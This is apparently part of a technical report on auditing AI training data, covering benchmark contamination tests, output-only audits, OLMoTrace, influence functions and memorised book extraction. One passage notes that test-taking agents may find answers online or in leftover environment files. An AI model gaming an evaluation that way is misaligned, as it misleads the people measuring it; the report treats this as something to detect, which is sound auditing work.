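Leaks change rankings only if some models benefit more than others. Xiao and Cheng compared 47 public models from 2024 or earlier on original and reworded questions. The two rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.997), and no model moved more than three places. The benefit may be less even among the four base models in the Benchleaking study, where ERNIE recited far more than the others.

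### When a leak is too small to detect

A test that finds no leak may have had little chance of finding one. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* gives a rough formula for the number of questions an auditor needs:

m ≈ (2.49 / (α × e))²

Here α is the share of the benchmark that leaked, and e is the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, measured in standard deviations of the unseen questions' scores. With m questions, the test should have an 80% chance of detecting the leak at the 5% significance level.

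| Share leaked | Questions needed if e = 1 | Questions needed if e = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 25 | 99 |
| 20% | 155 | 620 |
| 5% | 2,480 | 9,920 |

HumanEval has 164 questions and GPQA has 448, so a 5% leak in either would probably go unnoticed even with a fairly strong signal. In a competition paper with 30 questions, nearly half would have to leak for the leak to be detectable.

The formula underestimates how many questions a test needs. In nine experiments that used the number it gave, the test detected the leak between 1% and 74% of the time instead of the intended 80%. The typical experiment needed about 1.7 times as many questions. Simulating the planned test gave much better estimates.

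The form of the leak also affects detection. In one experiment, researchers continued training a small Pythia model on SQuAD questions, with four copies of each. Exact copies shifted the scores by 1.01 standard deviations, paraphrases by 0.70 and questions with their words in random order by 0.44. Training on the answers alone produced no measurable shift. A developer who trains only on an answer key might therefore escape this kind of test, even if the key raises the model's benchmark score.

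To estimate e, an auditor needs questions that the model has seen and similar ones that it has not. Such questions are rarely available for a closed model, so the auditor can't tell how much weight to give a negative result.

### Audits without token probabilities

CoDeC checks whether added context improves or worsens a model's predictions. Lau and colleagues adapted it to use only the model's output. They ask the model for the next token at selected points in a document, with and without similar documents placed before it, and count how often the added documents correct a wrong prediction or make a correct one wrong.

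Only about 10% of positions change, so Lau and colleagues choose 16 positions in each document from wording it shares with the added documents. An audit of 100 documents takes at most 3,200 queries. On 11 open base models, the method separated collections in the training data from unseen ones with an average AUC of 0.952. But all the unseen collections were newer than the models, so differences in date and topic may explain part of that separation.

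The method worked badly on the commercial services that Lau and colleagues tried. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, and produced the expected token at only about 1% of positions. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, collections that were probably in the training data scored much like new ones. A very capable model already predicts common text well, and extra context changes its predictions little, so this kind of test may get weaker as models improve. Lau and colleagues conclude that outputs alone can't prove that a developer trained on particular data.

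### Where an archive helps

If a model recites a test question, an archive search may find an older public source. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes leaked test questions from leaked source material by asking whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the leak. Privacy would not have prevented it for the invented chemistry question, because the exam board had already published the question in 2019. A capture from that year would support a developer's claim that its model learned the question from the board's website.

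The archive can also provide the original wording to compare with the model's output. Suppose the exam board wrote "sulphur" and listed the answers in one order, but the benchmark's makers changed both the spelling and the order. If the model reproduces the changed version, it probably trained on a copy of the benchmark, whereas if it reproduces the original, the source is more likely to be the exam paper or a revision site. If an archive holds successive versions of a benchmark, the same comparison could narrow down the date of a leaked copy.

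This kind of search is also useful before a test. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private medical benchmark based on published case reports. Nobody has leaked the questions, but a model may know the answers from the reports. A library could check which reports were on the open web before the model's training cutoff, and the benchmark's makers could then drop or replace the questions based on them.

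Deposit libraries also hold dated texts that few people have read, which could supply new questions. In the UK, printed works whose copyright has expired are the easiest to use, because an auditor may send passages from them to a commercial model. For example, a Victorian arithmetic paper that nobody has digitised could provide problems that are very unlikely to be in a training corpus. The auditor would have to modernise the money and measurements, search for online copies, and compare the difficulty of the new questions and the benchmark by testing both on a model that has seen neither. A question is no longer fully fresh once an auditor has sent it to a commercial model.

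An archive is of little use when test questions reach a model through private post-training data, which legal deposit doesn't cover. If a contractor copied a public benchmark into a set of practice problems, the archive would hold no evidence of the copying.

An archive also cannot show what a model looked up during a test. An agent with internet access may find the answers online, and an agent without it may find them in files left in the test environment. Angulo and colleagues recommend isolating the environment and reading the record of what the agent did. Even a private benchmark that no developer has trained on needs these checks for every run.

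## Tracing a model's output to its sources

An auditor can also start from something a model has written, such as the invented explanation of electrolysis that echoes an exam board's mark scheme, and ask where it came from. People use the word "attribution" for three different answers:

- **Matching** finds texts that contain the same wording.
- **Data attribution** estimates which training texts the output depends on.
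- **Authorship** names the person who first wrote the sentence and whoever published it.

These answers can all differ, and each needs different evidence. Matching needs only a collection to search, while data attribution needs the model's parameters and training data. Establishing authorship depends on dates and publishers' names, which deposit archives hold.

### How OLMoTrace finds matching text

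OLMoTrace is a matching tool for the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo models. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, it searches all 3.2 billion training documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. Find every run of words in the model's answer that also occurs word for word in the training data. A run can't continue past the end of a sentence or line, and it can't be part of a longer matching run.
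2. Multiply together the frequencies of the tokens in each run, and keep the runs with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer. This favours long runs and unusual words.
3. Fetch up to ten documents that contain each run. If there are more than ten, choose ten at random.
4. Merge overlapping runs, and merge extracts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, a keyword formula that favours documents sharing rare words with the user's question and the model's answer.

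The first step is fast because the training data is in a sorted index. The longest match is always next to the place where the answer's text would go, so the program needs only one lookup for each starting position. For answers averaging 458 tokens, the first three steps took 4.46 seconds on a machine with 64 virtual processors.

Liu and colleagues warn that the documents are neither causes of the answer nor citations for it. Many are only loosely related to it. When GPT-4o graded their relevance from 0 to 3, the top document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50.

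Like n-gram searches, OLMoTrace also does worse when the wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. For extracts longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace's score for ranking the true source near the top was 30 to 45 points below another tool's. Each new name split the match into short pieces that many other documents also contained.

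### Estimating what an output depends on

The most direct way to find out whether an output depends on a text is to retrain the model without it. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model:

influence of z on q = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here z is a training text and q is the output. The gradient g lists, for each parameter, how much the loss on a text changes when that parameter moves slightly. If the gradients of z and q are similar, the changes that helped the model predict z also helped it produce q. The Hessian H describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters move. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to directions in which the parameters can move without making other predictions much worse.

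Suppose a model has two parameters, and the output's gradient is (1, 1). Text A has the gradient (3, 0) and text B has (0, 1). Without H, A scores 3 and B scores 1. If H contains a curvature of 10 for the first parameter and 0.5 for the second, A scores 3/10 = 0.3 and B scores 1/0.5 = 2, so B ranks first.

The formula assumes that training continued until the loss could fall no further, but developers usually stop training large models earlier. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) adds that correcting for this in the usual ways changes what the formula measures, so the score no longer quite estimates the effect of removing a text.

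Storage is also a problem because each gradient is as large as the model. According to Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, the gradient for one training example takes up 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters and 62.4 gigabytes for one with 32 billion. They compress the larger gradient to about 116 kilobytes by keeping only its most informative directions and storing one bit for each. This takes about a quarter of a second per example on one high-end graphics processor.

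At that rate, processing OLMo 2's 3.2 billion training documents would take one processor about 25 years, or 1,000 processors nine days. The compressed gradients would need about 370 terabytes of storage, compared with roughly 200 million terabytes uncompressed. This estimate is rough because Heo and colleagues timed post-training examples, but it suggests that a large developer could do the calculation. An outside auditor usually has neither the training data nor the processors.

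### How well influence scores predict the effect of removing data

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes a common check called the linear datamodeling score. Researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of its data and add up the influence scores of the texts in each subset. They check whether these totals rank the subsets in the same order as the retrained models' outputs do. Heo and colleagues could do this much retraining only for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. For models with up to 32 billion parameters, they instead measured agreement with an uncompressed influence estimate, so this comparison would not reveal errors in that estimate.

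Researchers can also remove the highest-ranked texts and retrain the model. *DATE-LM* (2025) planted false facts in a model's training data, such as that caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, comes from Canada. The model repeated the false facts less often when retrained without the ten highest-ranked examples for each name.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a set of real facts in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. Removing the top documents chosen by TRAK, a common approximation of influence functions, lowered the model's accuracy by only 8%. Removing those chosen by EK-FAC, another approximation, lowered it by 30%. They traced part of the weakness to the way these methods calculate gradients. If the model gives a token probability p, the token's gradient contains the factor 1 − p, so a word predicted with 99% confidence contributes almost nothing, even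 if it is the fact being traced. Without that factor, removing TRAK's choices lowered accuracy by 40%. For EK-FAC, dropping the factor and scoring each document only on its ten strongest tokens increased the reduction to 46%.

Some methods also miss more sources when many documents state the same fact. Yu and colleagues trained a model on 50 invented facts and measured what share of the documents stating each fact different methods could find. TRAK found about 90% when each fact appeared in one document, but under 10% when it appeared in 50. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%, while BM25 keyword search did well throughout. Two corrections by Yu and colleagues brought several methods close to perfect results on this task, but in a real audit, the auditor would not know the correct documents and so could not check whether the corrections had worked.

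Those documents stated each fact in different words, but exact reprints cause a related problem. If a corpus contains 50 copies of a sentence, removing any one of them may barely affect the model's output, although removing all 50 would change it. Each copy could then get a score near zero even though the model learned the sentence from them.

Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models with and without the sentences that linked two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. They then tested methods for tracing facts that only the model with those sentences had learned. At best, 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both names. With one method on Wikipedia text, about two-thirds mentioned only one, and some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers warn that such mistakes could lead to unfair payments to writers or unwarranted blame.

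Running the formula on a deposit archive would not solve these problems. The formula scores any text, including text the model was never trained on, so a high score for a deposited article doesn't show that the developer had it.

### Books that models can recite

When the training data is unavailable, the best evidence that a model was trained on a source is often a long, rare passage that the model can reproduce. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, the pirated collection that Meta used to train its first LLaMA model. The researchers took a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book. For each passage, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would write exactly the next 50.

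A passage counted as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. This is a demanding threshold, because the model has to give each of the 50 tokens a probability of about 87% on average. The measure for a whole book is

coverage = (characters inside at least one extracted 50-token continuation) / (all characters in the book)

The table shows coverage at three higher thresholds. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, the first named plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*.

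| Model | Book | 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

All three models trained on Books3, so low coverage is not evidence that a book was missing from the training data. Averages also hide differences between books. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, yet it generated nearly the whole *Harry Potter* book when given its first few words.

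In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) also obtained long passages from four commercial models, including a few nearly complete books. They claim that the extracted text was in the training data, but make no claim about the rest of each book.

Requiring an exact match misses some memorised text. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages from its training data. The model could reproduce 1.42% of the passages exactly, and 2.57% with small differences allowed.

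### How long a match has to be

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the usual minimum for a claim of memorisation as 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper criticises a study that reported coverage of up to 90% of a book but counted matches of only five words, pooled from 100 outputs for each excerpt. A phrase such as "two cups on the table" can easily appear by chance in that much text.

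In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how the length of a continuation affects how often a model gets it right. Given the start of a Wikipedia passage, OLMo 2 32B wrote the next ten tokens correctly for 7.54% of passages from its training data. For similar passages from after its cutoff, the rate was 1.84%, about a quarter as high. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

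For each book, they set a threshold using a later book by the same author, published after the model's cutoff. The threshold was the score of the later book's highest-scoring passage, excluding quotations from older works. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised over two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* (68.5%), just over half of *The Hunger Games* (53.3%) and nearly a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates (31.3%). It had memorised almost nothing of a fourth book, *Killer Instinct*.

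A later book may differ in style or subject, but this is unlikely to explain the result, because 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still passed when the researchers made the threshold 100,000 times higher. Deposit libraries routinely receive new books, so they could supply the later titles for this kind of test.

Most of this memorised text would never appear in normal use. Even with 100,000 attempts per passage, the model would be expected to reproduce only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word.

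### Why recitation doesn't identify the copy

A model that reproduces a passage found in a book may have learned it from another source. Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, but Cooper and colleagues found that the model could reproduce four short parts of *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were widely copied quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech.

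The evidence of training is stronger for an ordinary paragraph that appears only in the book. The Llama models gave every passage in one 2025 book, which they could not have trained on, a probability below 10⁻¹⁵, except for the copyright notice and popular quotations. When a model gives a passage found only in one book a probability of 10%, predictable writing is not a plausible explanation, so the model must have trained on some copy of the passage. That copy could be in the publisher's e-book, a pirated scan or a long extract on a fan site.

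Small differences between editions sometimes narrow down the source of a model's output. The Books3 copy of *Harry Potter* has the British "Mum", but Llama 3.1 70B wrote "Mom" when it recited the book. The model may also have trained on an American edition, or it may have replaced the word with the more common American one. A library with both editions could check whether the model's output also matches the American edition in other places where the two differ.

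### Finding the earliest source

If a library ran a search like OLMoTrace's on its own archive, the results would look much the same, but a matching page might be a copy that the developer never had. The copy that the model learned from might be missing from the archive.

An archive is much more useful for finding out who published a passage first. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the later book that Cooper and colleagues paired with *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". A model can recite those lines without having trained on the novel, because Poe published the poem in 1845. The researchers checked such quotations on the web, but a deposit library could also check its older printed books.

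To find the earliest copy of a passage, a library would need to change OLMoTrace's method so that it sorts matches by date instead of relevance and groups repeated captures of the same page. It would also need to return every match, because if a passage had 500 copies, a random choice of ten would include the earliest only 2% of the time.

Consider an invented example. An open-weight model writes: "The lock-keeper at Marlock Weir, who had counted the swans each morning since 1971, found none on the day the river turned green." The library holds four versions:

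| Copy | Evidence of the date | Wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Marlock Gazette*, a local newspaper | Printed issue of 12 March 2016 | "counted swans every morning" |
| Reprint on a national newspaper's website | Captured on 15 March 2016 | "counted swans every morning" |
| Reprint in an e-book of nature writing | Deposited in May 2018 | "counted swans every morning" |
| Forum post | Captured on 2 June 2019 | "counted the swans each morning" |

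A search for shared runs of 13 words finds only the forum post, because the longest run that the other versions share with the output is 12 words long. A search for shorter runs also finds the two reprints and ranks the national newspaper first. It misses the *Gazette*, whose website is behind a paywall and whose printed issue nobody has scanned. But the national newspaper's page includes a credit to the *Gazette*, so the auditor asks for the printed issue and finds the article.

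As far as the archive shows, the *Gazette* published the sentence first, and the article's byline names the reporter. But the reporter may have taken it from a council press release that the library never received.

The model's wording matches the forum post rather than the newspaper's version, which suggests that the developer had the post or a copy of it. This is more likely if Common Crawl captured the post before the training cutoff. But the model could have learned the newspaper's version and changed two words.

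At 23 words, the sentence is also too short to support a claim of memorisation on its own. The auditor could run the model inside the library, give it the sentence and see what it writes next. If the forum post quoted only that sentence but the model continues with the next 50 tokens of the *Gazette* article, the model must have trained on a fuller copy of the article, though any of the three could have supplied it.
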